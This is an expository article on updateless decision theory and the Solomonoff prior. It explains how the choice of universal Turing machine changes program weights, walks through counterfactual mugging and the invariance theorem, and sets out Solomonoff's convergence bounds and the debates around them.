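# The choice of universal Turing machine and the non-uniqueness of measures over computations in updateless decision-making

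## What is a measure over computations, and what does an updateless agent do with it?

A measure over computations assigns a non-negative weight to every computer program, or to the world that the program computes. The idea comes from the theory of inductive inference, where Ray Solomonoff proposed such a measure in 1964 as a general method for predicting how a sequence of observations will continue. Since 2009, some writers on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, have also used these measures. Their "updateless" agent weighs all the programs once, before it has observed anything, picks the rule for acting that does best under those weights, and follows it whatever it later observes. The usual weights favour short programs, but a program that is short in one programming language can be long in another, and no theorem shows that any one language is the right one.

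### Programs and their weights

A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised computer with a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, following a finite table of rules. The table determines what the machine does, such as adding numbers or printing the digits of pi. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its input starts with a prefix, a string of bits that describes the machine to imitate. An ordinary computer running an interpreter for a programming language is close to a universal machine, except that its memory is finite. There are infinitely many universal machines because there are infinitely many ways to encode a machine as a string (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*). The reference machine is the universal machine that a theorist chooses for measuring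 the length of programs.

A program is a finite string of bits, and a world is whatever the reference machine computes from it. Treating real worlds as the output of programs is a substantive assumption. Rathmanner and Hutter defend it by arguing that scientific models consist of precise rules, which a machine can follow. They handle quantum randomness by giving the machine a source of random bits.

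Equal weights work for a finite list, where each of N programs gets 1/N. On an infinite list, each equal share would be zero, and so would the total. The standard choice is to give each program a weight of 2^(−length), so that every extra bit halves the weight. If every bit string counts as a program, however, the total is infinite, because there are 2^n strings of each length n and their weights add up to 1.

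The solution is to require that the programs be prefix-free, which means that no program is the beginning of another. Suppose a fair coin supplies the machine's input bit by bit. The flips begin with a particular n-bit program with probability 2^(−n). If the programs are prefix-free, a sequence of flips can begin with at most one of them, so these events are mutually exclusive and their probabilities sum to at most one.

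Two quantities follow. The Kolmogorov complexity of an output x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x on the reference machine. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate it with a pair of thousand-digit numbers. A one-line loop prints a thousand 9s. For a thousand random digits, no program is much shorter than the number itself. The Solomonoff prior of x, written M(x), is the probability that the machine's output begins with x when coin flips supply the input:

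M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

A toy machine with five programs is enough to see the arithmetic.

| Program | What the machine prints | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000000… for ever | 1/2 |
| 10 | 010101… for ever | 1/4 |
| 110 | 01, then nothing more, though it never stops | 1/8 |
| 1110 | 011111… for ever | 1/16 |
| 1111 | nothing, though it never stops | 1/16 |

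The weights add up to exactly one. Programs 10, 110 and 1110 all print something that begins with 01, so M(01) = 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 7/16. The shortest of them has two bits, so K(01) = 2 on this machine, and it contributes more than half of the sum. Only program 10 prints 010, so M(010) = 1/4, and the probability that the next symbol after 01 is 0 is M(010)/M(01) = (1/4)/(7/16) = 4/7. The probability of a 1 is 1/7. The remaining 2/7 comes from program 110, which prints nothing after 01.

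Because of such programs, M is a semimeasure, a probability assignment whose total may be less than one. We can't fix this by removing the silent programs beforehand, because no general procedure can tell whether a program that has printed nothing for a million steps will ever print again. But we can approximate M(x) by running all the programs in parallel for longer and longer, adding a program's weight to the tally for x as soon as its output reaches x. The tally approaches M(x) and never exceeds it, but we can't tell at any stage how far it still has to go. Mathematicians call a quantity that can be approximated this way lower-semicomputable.

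The toy machine is not universal. A universal machine has infinitely many programs, and some of them keep reading coin flips while they print, which is how worlds that involve chance get weight.

One can also start from predictors instead of programs. Take every lower-semicomputable semimeasure ν, give each a positive weight w(ν) that is itself lower-semicomputable, keep the sum of the weights to at most one, and average:

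ξ(x) = the sum of w(ν) · ν(x) over all ν.

The result is a universal mixture, such as the Solomonoff prior. Rathmanner and Hutter present its weighting as a compromise between Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory consistent with the observations, and William of Ockham, who advised keeping the simplest. The mixture includes every program but gives long programs little weight.

### From prediction to choice

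Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) applied weighted programs to decision-making. Dai treats an agent's decision procedure as a subroutine S that takes everything the agent remembers and perceives as its input X and returns a decision Y. Dai models the physical universe as a program that calls S. If S returned a different output on X, every program that calls S on X would run differently. So the agent should choose the output that makes the programs run as it would like.

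Dai lets the agent have preferences about whole combinations of histories, one history for each program. In the simplest case, what the agent wants from one program does not depend on what happens in another, and then its preferences boil down to a weight for each program and a utility for each way in which that program might run. Call a rule that fixes an action for every possible history of observations a policy. Write w(p) for the weight of program p, and U(p, π) for the utility of p's world when the agent follows policy π. The updateless agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

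V(π) = the sum of w(p) · U(p, π) over all programs p.

In this version the agent picks a whole policy at once, whereas in Dai's first version it picked one output at a time, after the input had arrived. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out both formally, calling the first version UDT1 and the policy version UDT1.1. The difference matters when separate runs of the agent have to coordinate. Suppose a program runs the agent once on input 1 and once on input 2, and pays out only if one run answers A and the other answers B. If each run considers only its own answer, both reason the same way, and there is no obvious reason for one to answer A and the other B. A UDT1.1 agent compares complete mappings from inputs to outputs before any input arrives, so it can choose "A on 1, B on 2" and then look up the answer for the input it receives.

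McAllister's definitions also include a "mathematical intuition", a function that gives the probability of each combination of program histories if the agent adopted a given mapping. An agent needs a function like this when it cannot work out how the programs will run. Dai regards this as an open problem. The formula for V(π) avoids the problem because it is defined for an agent that can trace the consequences of every policy.

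A more familiar kind of agent conditions on its observations before choosing an action. When it sees o, it discards every program in which it would not have seen o, rescales the remaining weights to sum to one, and takes the action with the highest expected utility under the new weights. It repeats this at each new observation.

In everyday problems the two agents behave alike. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability that the ball will be red, and it earns a logarithmic score, a rule under which honest probabilities do best on average. An updateless agent looks for the policy with the best average score over all the orders in which the balls might be drawn. Under that policy it answers 1/2 before the first draw, 4/9 if the first ball was red, and 3/8 if the second was red as well. Conditioning gives the same answers.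 What the agent says after two red balls affects its score only in the orders that begin with two red balls. The other orders add the same amount to the value of every answer, so ignoring them and rescaling the weights of the remaining orders doesn't change which answer is best.

This fails when the outcome in a world where the agent never sees o still depends on what the agent would do if it saw o.

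### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case of that kind. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict the agent's choices, has tossed a fair coin that came up tails, and it asks the agent for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on tails. The agent did not know of the arrangement beforehand and will never meet Omega again.

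For the updateless agent, the heads world and the tails world each have weight 1/2. Taking utility to be dollars, the policy of paying when asked is worth

½ · (−$100) + ½ · $10,000 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing in either world. So it pays. The conditioning agent has seen tails. Its weight on the heads world is now zero, paying costs $100, refusing costs nothing, and it refuses.

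Omega does not have to be infallible. In Dai's treatment of the case, which swaps heads and tails, paying is worthwhile if the decision to pay makes a favourable prediction sufficiently more likely. If that decision raises the probability of a favourable prediction by d, the policy gains ½ · $10,000 · d and loses $50 in expectation, so d only has to exceed one percentage point.

Nesov did not think that the sum settled the matter. He wrote that giving up the money seems absurd from where the agent stands, because the coin has landed and the $10,000 exists only in a branch that did not happen. He also supposed the coin to be deterministic, so that practically no branch of a many-worlds universe shows heads either. The case for paying is that, before the toss, the same agent would gladly have signed a contract that penalised it for refusing. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* counts this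 reversal against both of the leading theories, causal decision theory (choose the act with the best effects) and evidential decision theory (choose the act that is the best news). Agents that follow either one would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked beforehand, but would refuse Omega when the time came. The updateless agent's preference does not reverse, because it never replaces the weights it started with.

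A commenter on Nesov's post pointed out a drawback of this by imagining a second being, No-mega, who asks for nothing and pays $10,000 to exactly those agents who would have refused Omega. Suppose the worlds with No-mega have total weight q and the worlds with Omega have total weight 1 − q. Paying Omega is then worth $4,950 · (1 − q) and refusing is worth $10,000 · q, so refusing is better once q is above about 0.33. A conditioning agent could ignore No-mega after meeting Omega, but an updateless agent can't, because meeting Omega doesn't change its q. Its decision still depends on how much weight it initially gave to worlds that it can now see are not its own.

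### Why an agent needs weights even if every world is real

Dai considers the natural setting for the theory to be the Level IV multiverse, in which, as the physicist Max Tegmark hypothesized, every mathematical structure exists physically. If we restrict this multiverse to computations, every program runs. The agent still needs weights and can't just add up the utilities, even though it no longer has to guess which program is the real one.

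The unweighted sum usually has no definite value. Number the programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose that paying, compared with refusing, loses one unit of utility in every odd-numbered world and gains one in every even-numbered world. Added in numerical order, the running total goes −1, 0, −1, 0, …. If one instead adds two even-numbered worlds for every odd-numbered one, the total grows without limit in favour of paying, and with two odd-numbered worlds for every even-numbered one it grows without limit in favour of refusing. All three orders include every world exactly once. If the programs are given weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the sum becomes −1/2 + 1/4 − 1/8 + …, which is −1/3 in whatever order one adds the terms, so the agent should refuse. Weights with a finite total always give the sum a definite value that doesn't depend on the order, so long as the utilities stay within fixed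 bounds.

*Summary of UDASSA*, a sketch of a theory that applies Solomonoff's measure to observers, offers a way to picture such weights. In this picture, infinitely many universal machines run all possible programs, and the measure of an object is a fraction. But fractions of an infinite collection are undefined until we choose a way to sample from it, and the Solomonoff prior samples by using coin flips as the input to a particular machine.

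But many other weights would have worked equally well. Suppose we swap them within each neighbouring pair, so that program 2 has 1/2 and program 1 has 1/4, program 4 has 1/8 and program 3 has 1/16, and so on. The weights still add up to one, and every program still has a positive share, but the value of paying is now +1/3, so the agent should pay. Because the weights sum to one, at most a thousand programs can have a weight of 1/1000 or more. The weights must therefore shrink eventually, and very long programs get very little. But the first thousand programs, or the first trillion, can be ranked in any order by weight.

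The difficulty is easy to miss in counterfactual mugging because the fair coin supplies the weights, but even there the equal weights are something of a convenience. In the discussion of *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010), a reader noted that people weight heads and tails equally because they see no reason for either world to have the higher Solomonoff prior, whereas an ideal updateless agent would use the actual values. The participants disagreed about whether Solomonoff's weights belong to the theory. Nesov remarked that the algorithms under discussion did not implement the theory in the sense that involves all possible programs and a universal prior over them. cousin_it replied that the theory proper does not include the universal prior and can run on any prior.

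The formula for V(π) takes the weights as given, whether they are read as probabilities or as degrees of concern for different worlds. The updateless agent uses them to rank policies, and no later observation will correct them. If the weights come from program lengths, they depend on the choice of reference machine. The invariance theorem guarantees that changing the machine alters Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the output. Whether this bound is enough to keep the agent's ranking of policies the same depends on how large the constant can be.

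## How far can the weights change when the reference machine changes?

### The invariance theorem

Let R and T be two universal machines. Because R can imitate T, there is a string t such that R, given t followed by any program p, prints what T prints when given p alone. Solomonoff called such a string "translation instructions" in his 1964 paper, as quoted in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025). A programmer would call it an interpreter for T's language written in R's language. Its length in bits is the compiler constant.

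Suppose p is the shortest program with which T prints x. Then t followed by p makes R print x. R may have a shorter program for x than this one, but its shortest program can't be longer, so

K_R(x) ≤ K_T(x) + length of t.

T can imitate R in the same way, with some string r, so K_T(x) ≤ K_R(x) + length of r. This proves the invariance theorem. If c is the larger of the lengths of t and r, the complexities of x on the two machines differ by at most c bits. Neither t nor r depends on x, so the same c applies to a ten-bit message and the text of an encyclopedia.

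The version for the Solomonoff prior takes only a little longer, and Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, gives a compact derivation. Coin flips begin with t with probability 2^(−length of t). When they do, R handles all the later flips as T would have handled them, so its output begins with x with probability M_T(x). R may have other ways of printing x as well. Hence

M_R(x) ≥ 2^(−length of t) · M_T(x).

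Exchanging the machines gives a bound in the other direction, and together they give

2^(−c) · M_T(x) ≤ M_R(x) ≤ 2^c · M_T(x).

A difference of c bits in length changes the weight by a factor of 2^c. Ten bits can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand, and twenty bits by a factor of about a million.

The difference in complexity between two outputs can change by more than either bound alone, because one output can become more complex while the other becomes simpler. Suppose that x is simpler than y by g bits on R. On T, x may be more complex than it was on R by as much as the length of r, and y may be simpler by as much as the length of t. So the theorem guarantees that x is still simpler than y on T only if g is greater than the sum of the two lengths.

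Changing the length of every program by the same number of bits doesn't affect how an updateless agent ranks policies. If every program became 50 bits longer, every weight would shrink by a factor of 2^50, and so would the value V(π) of every policy. The ranking can change only if some worlds gain bits relative to others, and the theorem limits this relative gain to the combined length of r and t.

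### There is no largest constant

The theorem gives a constant for each pair of machines, but no single constant works for all pairs. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows this with a simple example.

If we toss a fair coin a million times and call the resulting string s, then almost certainly no short program prints s on an ordinary universal machine, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of this length. Fewer than one in a million of these strings can have a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself. The weight of s on the ordinary machine, which Müller calls U_nice, is therefore near 2^(−1,000,000).

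We can now build a second machine, U_bad. If the first bit of its input is 0, it prints s and stops. If the first bit is 1, it runs U_nice on the rest of the input. U_bad is universal, since it can do whatever U_nice can do with one extra bit of input. But half of all sequences of coin flips begin with 0, and U_bad prints s on all of them, so the weight of s on U_bad is more than 1/2.

U_bad can imitate U_nice with a compiler constant of one bit. For U_nice to imitate U_bad, it needs a prefix that makes it print s when followed by a 0. That prefix plus the 0 is a program for s, so the prefix must be about a million bits long. A longer random string would make the constant in this direction larger, without limit.

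On U_bad, every output except s has exactly half the weight it has on U_nice, so the proportions among those outputs stay the same. A similar machine can favor any thousand strings, in any order. On this machine, the program 0 prints the first string, 10 the second, 110 the third and so on, and a thousand 1s followed by any program runs that program on U_nice. The machine is also universal, and it gives the thousand strings weights that decrease in the chosen order. The programs 0 and 10 could also run any computable worlds instead of printing fixed strings.

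Müller thinks 2^(−1,000,000) is clearly a better answer than 1/2 for the probability of s. It is difficult to give that judgement a mathematical meaning, because in this theory "all the universal computers are created equal". Müller's attempt to define a natural machine starts from the asymmetry between the two constants.

### Estimates for reasonable languages

The constants may be smaller between languages that people would choose in practice than they are for U_bad. Andrey Kolmogorov, who arrived at the theorem independently of Solomonoff and published it in 1965, doubted that anyone could choose a language in a non-arbitrary way. But in a remark quoted by Bauwens and colleagues, he said he thought that reasonable candidates would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, and that the complexity of *War and Peace* was therefore well defined for practical purposes. This is reasonable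 for a novel, whose shortest description probably runs to millions of bits. A difference of hundreds of bits matters more for short strings, which, as Müller points out, are often what artificial intelligence and physics deal with. If the laws of a world fit into a few hundred bits, the constant is as large as the complexity we want to measure.

Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin wanted a smaller constant. He observed that complexity often appears in the exponent of a formula, where a constant must be in the tens of bits to be acceptable in practice. He designed a universal language to achieve this, and thought that some version of it would differ from other natural languages by no more than several tens of bits. He wrote that the arbitrariness would ideally be only a few bits, but that this would require a very explicit idea of what "natural" means. Bauwens and colleagues report that his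 language seems never to have been used since, in practice or in theory.

The computer scientist John Tromp wrote a universal machine in 425 bits of combinatory logic, a formalism in which programs consist of functions applied to other functions. He also computed a constant that textbooks normally leave unspecified. Describing two strings x and y together takes at most 1,876 bits more than describing x and then describing y with the help of x's shortest program. *Binary Lambda Calculus* describes a different language, which Tromp designed to keep such constants low. In that language, a universal machine takes 232 bits and the constant falls from 1,876 bits to 657.

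These numbers measure how compactly a language can describe its own interpreter and do routine jobs, not how far apart two languages are. Bounding that distance takes an interpreter for one language written in the other. Tromp wrote one in his own language for Brainfuck, a minimal language with eight commands, and it is 829 bits long. Describing an output in the byte-based version of Tromp's language therefore takes at most about 829 bits more than describing it in Brainfuck. He gives no figure for the opposite direction and leaves that interpreter as an exercise.

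Bauwens and colleagues are more pessimistic about ordinary programming languages. They recall that an interpreter or compiler for a language like Pascal could sometimes fit into several kilobytes on the 8-bit computers of several decades ago, which had 32 kilobytes of memory. That suggests constants of 10^4 to 10^5 bits, although they call the analogy rough.

| Basis of the estimate | Constant in bits | Factor by which a weight could change |
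|---|---|---|
| Levin's "tens", taken as 30 | 30 | about 10^9 |
| Kolmogorov's "hundreds", taken as 300 | 300 | about 10^90 |
| Tromp's Brainfuck interpreter (one direction) | 829 | about 10^250 |
| Old Pascal interpreters, low end | 10,000 | about 10^3,010 |
| Old Pascal interpreters, high end | 100,000 | about 10^30,103 |

Kolmogorov's and Levin's figures are expert opinions. The others come from actual programs, which give only upper limits because a shorter interpreter may exist. The Pascal figure is probably too high for this purpose, because Pascal is a fairly rich language and its interpreters had to run at a tolerable speed on real hardware. Speed matters here only for measures that penalize running time as well as length. The Brainfuck figure is probably low as a guide to languages in general, because the language is so small. An interpreter between two minimal languages looks achievable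 in under a thousand bits, and one between two languages that people actually program in looks achievable in several thousand or more.

The last column gives the theorem's upper bound on the change, which is a factor of about a billion even for a constant of 30 bits. The actual change for a particular pair of worlds may be far smaller, because much of an interpreter's length is overhead that every program would share, and shared overhead cancels when an agent compares policies. No source here measures how much remains after that cancellation.

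### Which statements survive a bounded change?

Bauwens and colleagues separate statements about complexity that stay true when every value shifts by a bounded amount from statements that may not. Much of the mathematical theory is of the first kind. For instance, the complexity of a pair of strings, each at most n bits long, is at most the sum of their separate complexities plus a term that grows like log n. If changing the machine adds at most 500 bits to each complexity, the bound still holds with a larger constant in that term.

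Some results that seem to depend on the reference machine have a stronger version that holds for every machine. For example, no program can compute the complexity of every string. This result is about exact values, which depend on the machine, but its proof also shows that no program can compute any function that stays within a fixed distance of the complexity.

Other statements have no version that holds across machines. On some universal machines the complexity of every string is even, and on others it is always odd, so whether a string has even complexity is a fact about the machine alone. Andrei Muchnik and Semen Positselsky give a less artificial case, which concerns the set of all correct upper bounds on prefix complexity (the kind that uses prefix-free programs). On some machines but not others, one can settle whether any given program halts by checking a list of proposed bounds against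 this set, with the whole list drawn up in advance. Whether x is simpler than y also depends on the machine, unless their complexities differ by more than the constants.

Complexity appears in an exponent in one application to statistics. Someone claims that a record of 1,000 bits came from tossing a fair coin. Under that claim, every 1,000-bit record has probability 2^(−1,000), yet a thousand zeros would discredit it and a typical irregular record would not. Algorithmic information theory explains the difference by the low complexity of the zeros. There are about 2^k events of complexity k or less, so an observer who would treat any of them as evidence against the coin should multiply the probability of the one that occurred by 2^k. A smaller product is stronger evidence that the coin was not fair.

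Suppose the record has complexity 970 on one machine. The product is 2^(970 − 1,000) = 2^(−30), or about one in a billion, which looks like strong evidence against the coin. If the record has complexity 1,000 on another machine, the product is 1 and there is no evidence against the coin. A constant of 30 bits, within the range that Levin hoped for, is enough to reverse the conclusion. A record of a thousand zeros would be a much safer case, because its product of around 2^(−900) would stay tiny even if the complexity changed by several hundred bits. Bauwens and colleagues see no practical hope of using a specific complexity function to set a standard of statistical proof in court, since this would require far more precision than the estimates above provide.

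The value of a policy, V(π), also depends exponentially on program length, because it sums utilities weighted by 2^(−length). If a new reference machine lengthens one world's program by 30 bits more than another's, the second world's weight relative to the first grows by a factor of about a billion.

### Choosing a machine is choosing the weights

The machine that ranks a thousand chosen strings still leaves everything else in the proportions that U_nice gave it, but the choice of machine allows wider changes than that. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, compare Solomonoff priors with universal mixtures, which are weighted averages of predictors. Mathematicians already knew that any Solomonoff prior is within a constant factor of any universal mixture. Wood and colleagues showed that the two definitions produce exactly the same set of priors, except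 that the empty string always has probability 1 for a machine and less than 1 for a mixture.

It is easy to get from a machine to a mixture. A universal machine has a codeword for each machine it can imitate, and every program that prints anything consists of a codeword followed by a program for the imitated machine. Group the programs by codeword. The group for machine number i contributes

2^(−length of codeword i) · (probability that machine i prints x when fed coin flips)

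to M(x). Every lower-semicomputable semimeasure gives the output probabilities of some machine, again leaving aside the empty string. So the sum over all the groups is a universal mixture, in which the length of each codeword fixes a weight.

The other direction is the important one for an agent that has to choose its weights. Suppose we want to give one semimeasure weight 5/8, a second weight 3/16, and all the others the remaining 3/16. Since 5/8 = 1/2 + 1/8, we assign the first two codewords, 0 and 100. Since 3/16 = 1/8 + 1/16, we assign the second 101 and 1100. None of these codewords is a prefix of another. The unused strings are those that begin with 1101 or 111. Their total weight is 1/16 + 1/8 = 3/16, which is the weight left for the other semimeasures. The new machine reads a codeword and then runs the corresponding machine on the input that follows.

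In general, we can only approximate the weights from below. Whenever an approximation rises, the construction adds codewords to make up the difference. A theorem about prefix-free codes guarantees room for them as long as the weights sum to at most one.

Sterkenburg (2017), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, noticed a gap in the original proof. Many different machines have the same output probabilities, so a list that contains a machine for every semimeasure may still omit some machines, and the new machine might then not imitate every machine. The repair is to insert a machine that is already universal at a place in the list where it doesn't change any of the probabilities, and such a place always exists.

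So choosing a reference machine means choosing the whole weight function. The theorist can choose any weights that meet the conditions for a universal mixture. U_bad is just the machine for a theorist who wants half of the weight on s.

Solomonoff's condition on the reference machine is stricter than Kolmogorov's, but it does not narrow the choice of complexity function. Kolmogorov required only that the machine describe every string as briefly as any other machine does, up to a constant. Solomonoff required that it imitate every other machine by means of a prefix. A machine that accepts only programs of even length can meet the first condition but not the second. For every machine that meets Kolmogorov's condition, Bauwens and colleagues construct one that meets Solomonoff's and gives every string the same complexity. They show that a program that starts with enough zeros is never the shortest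 program for its output, so programs that start this way can be reassigned to run a universal machine without shortening any description.

Requiring a prior to come from a universal machine excludes some priors that dominance alone would allow. A prior is dominant if, for every lower-semicomputable semimeasure, it gives each string at least some fixed positive fraction of the probability that the semimeasure gives it. All universal mixtures are dominant, but Wood and colleagues found others by adjusting a dominant prior, while keeping it dominant, so that the first symbol is 0 or 1 with probability exactly 1/2 each. The adjusted prior can't come from a universal machine. A universal machine will sometimes simulate a machine that never prints anything, so the probabilities of its two possible first symbols must add up to less than one.

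### Does the prior favour simplicity?

Solomonoff gave two reasons for feeding fair coin flips to the machine. The first is that we have no grounds for thinking one input more likely than another of the same length, so they should be equally probable. The second is that shorter inputs get more probability than longer ones, which fits Ockham's preference for simple theories. Both reasons depend on the coin being fair. If the coin instead gives 0 with probability 0.9, the input 1 has probability 0.1, but ten zeros in a row have probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35. A ten-bit program can then be more than three times as probable as a one-bit program.

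Sterkenburg proved that feeding the machine flips of a biased coin instead of a fair one doesn't change the set of available priors. For any universal machine that receives biased flips, another universal machine that receives fair flips has the same output probabilities, and vice versa. The coin could be replaced by any computable source of random bits that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, as long as it gives every codeword of the machine some chance of appearing. Sterkenburg concludes that the properties that come from the fair coin are "artifacts of a particular choice of characterization" and can't support an appeal to indifference or to Ockham's razor.

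This is an objection to the justification for the prior. Short programs do get more weight once we have chosen a machine and a fair coin. But the same prior can favour short inputs under one description and inputs full of zeros under another, so the shortness of the inputs can't be what makes the prior reasonable. Any case for calling the favoured worlds simple has to come from the choice of machine.

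Marcus Hutter gave a different argument for simplicity, which concerns the weights in a mixture. If semimeasure number i has weight 2^(−K(i)), no other admissible weight function gives any semimeasure more than a constant multiple of that weight. Hutter took this to show that these weights are the best. Sterkenburg replies that every universal mixture can be written with weights that have the same property. The mixture with Hutter's weights is itself in the list of semimeasures, at some number k. Any universal mixture gives number k some weight, which we can distribute among the components of Hutter's mixture in proportion to 2^(−K(i)). Every string keeps the same probability, because we have only replaced a mixture by its parts, but every semimeasure now has at least a fixed fraction of Hutter's weight. U_bad and U_nice both pass this test, so it can't favour one over the other.

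Hutter's observation limits how complex the favoured semimeasures can be. For any admissible weights there is a constant C such that semimeasure number i has a weight of at most C · 2^(−K(i)), with K measured on an ordinary machine. Sufficiently complex semimeasures must therefore get very little weight, whatever the reference machine. But C can be arbitrarily large. For U_bad it is around 2^1,000,000, so the bound rules nothing out until the complexity reaches about a million bits.

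Dominance holds under all of these changes of machine, and Wood and colleagues note that it is the only property needed to prove that Solomonoff's method of prediction converges. The machine determines only how large the guaranteed fraction is. A sufficiently poor choice can make this fraction arbitrarily small, and Young points out that the bound on the prior's prediction errors then becomes arbitrarily large.

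## Why does the choice of machine stop mattering for prediction?

### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

Suppose a computable random process produces a sequence of bits, and a forecaster who doesn't know the process uses the Solomonoff prior M to predict each bit from the ones before it. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the forecaster's expected total error is finite, even if the sequence is infinite.

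Call the process the source, and write μ(x) for the probability that its output begins with x. The complexity of the source, K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine turn coin flips into output with the probabilities of μ. Before each bit, take the difference between the probability that M gives to a 0 and the probability that μ gives to it, and square this difference. In the form given by Vitányi and Li in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, the theorem is

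expected sum of the squared differences ≤ (ln 2)/2 · K(μ).

The expectation averages over the sequences the source might produce, weighted by their probabilities. Each bit of complexity adds (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35, to the bound.

The proof starts from dominance. The coin-flip argument that bounds one machine's prior by another's also works for the source's shortest program, so for every string x,

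M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x), and therefore ln(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ K(μ) · ln 2.

The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, each given the bits before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term per bit, and the sum can't exceed K(μ) · ln 2, however long x is. The expected value of each term, given the bits so far, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard non-negative measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, treat the total divergence as the crucial quantity because a finite bound on it makes several other measures of error shrink to zero.

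The last step uses Pinsker's inequality. With two possible symbols, the divergence is at least twice the squared difference between the probabilities. The squared differences therefore add up to at most K(μ) · ln 2 / 2, which is the theorem. Because their total is finite, the differences must approach zero, so with probability one the forecaster's probabilities approach the true ones.

### What a worse machine costs

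Suppose the source takes 1,000 bits on machine R and 1,500 on machine T. The bound on total expected squared error is about 347 for a forecaster who uses R and about 520 for one who uses T. The difference of about 173 stays the same however long the data run, because the extra 500 bits enter the proof only once, in the source's initial weight. Spread over a million predictions, this difference is equivalent to being off by 1.3 percentage points each time, and over a billion, by 0.04 of a point.

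The same figures limit how much the two forecasters can disagree. The squared difference between their probabilities is at most twice the sum of their squared errors, so its expected total is at most about 1,730.

If the source always produces the same sequence, we can count the forecaster's mistakes. M gives every initial part of the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−K(μ)). Each time the forecaster makes a mistake by giving the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, the probability of the sequence so far falls by at least half. It can therefore make at most K(μ) mistakes, which is 1,000 on R and 1,500 on T. This limits the number of mistakes but not when they occur.

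For random sources, counting wrong guesses is harder. Hutter (1999), in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, pointed out that Solomonoff's theorem gives no satisfactory bound on how many more wrong guesses the forecaster makes than someone who knows the source. As far as the theorem shows, the forecaster could still make infinitely many wrong guesses when the informed person makes only finitely many. Hutter's own bound on the difference rules this out for computable sources.

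### Competing with every computable predictor

The theorem assumes a computable source, and the real world might not be one. In the mailing-list discussion *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Dai (2009) objected that we have no reason to assume the universe must be computable. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that Solomonoff's prior doesn't need that assumption, because it is meant to match any computable predictor that someone might use. A physicist may believe in uncomputable laws, but if the physicist's reasoning about them is computable, the mixture already includes the resulting predictions.

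Under logarithmic loss, a forecaster who gave probability q to the bit that came up loses log₂(1/q) bits, so a forecaster who uses the mixture M loses log₂(1/M(x)) bits in total on a string x. If a rival predictor ν has weight w in the mixture, then M(x) is at least w · ν(x), and the forecaster's total loss exceeds the rival's by at most log₂(1/w) bits. As Sterkenburg (2026) emphasises in *Solomonoff Induction*, this guarantee holds on every finite sequence, with no assumption about where the sequence came from. For a rival with weight 2^(−100), the difference is at most 100 bits, even if the data come from an uncomputable source.

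This also applies to two forecasters with different reference machines. If the compiler constant between the machines is 500 bits, their total losses differ by at most 500 bits on any data. But Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these priors, there are sequences on which the predictions never converge. One forecaster can keep gaining a tenth of a bit on the other and losing it again at a later step, forever, while the difference between their total losses stays bounded. By Solomonoff's theorem, every computable source gives such sequences a total probability of zero.

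The competitive argument also gives no reason to prefer a particular machine, since every universal mixture has the same kind of guarantee, with different constants. Abram Demski, another participant in the 2009 discussion, added that some uncomputable distributions dominate Solomonoff's prior, so the aim of matching every computable predictor doesn't single out that prior either.

Dai tested Yudkowsky's reply by imagining a being with a hypercomputer, a hypothetical device that can compute things no Turing machine can. At each step the being works out which bit the Solomonoff forecaster will guess and supplies the other one, so the forecaster is always wrong. The simple computable rule "always guess 0" is right whenever the forecaster guesses 1. This must happen infinitely often, because if the forecaster kept guessing 0, it would see only 1s and eventually switch. The simple rule therefore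 gets infinitely far ahead in correct guesses. Yudkowsky answered that forecasts should be scored logarithmically. He expected the forecaster's probabilities to approach 1/2, so that its score would fall only a finite amount behind that of someone who treated each bit as a fair coin flip.

Dai later gave an example without an adversary. A bet on 1 always pays 2^(−100), while a bet on 0 pays 1 if the next bit is 0 and nothing otherwise. The sequence is made up of runs of 1s separated by single 0s, and the lengths of the runs grow faster than any computable function. A person who knows this should bet on 1 every time after the first few rounds. The Solomonoff forecaster bets on 0 whenever it gives 0 a probability above 2^(−100), which keeps happening at points in the sequence that have short descriptions. Dai argued that the forecaster falls behind the person without limit.

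Both examples need an uncomputable sequence, so neither contradicts Solomonoff's theorem. The betting example is the stronger objection to the competitive argument, though, because it involves no adversary. Assigning a probability of 2^(−50) to an event that won't happen adds almost nothing to logarithmic loss, but when the payoffs are this lopsided, it is enough to change the bet.

### Short data and prior knowledge

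Rathmanner and Hutter accept that the choice of machine matters when there is little data. They note that for any short string x and any finite continuation of it, we can choose a universal machine that predicts that continuation.

A variant of U_bad shows how the choice of machine stops mattering. If the input begins with 0, the variant prints ten 0s and then 1s forever. Otherwise it runs U_nice as before. Suppose U_nice gives ten 0s in a row a probability of 1/5. The variant gives them 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/5 = 0.6, and at least 0.5 of this comes with a 1 as the next bit. So after ten 0s, it gives a 1 a probability of at least 0.5/0.6 = 5/6. If the eleventh bit is another 0, this rules out the favoured program, and the variant makes the same predictions as U_nice from then on.

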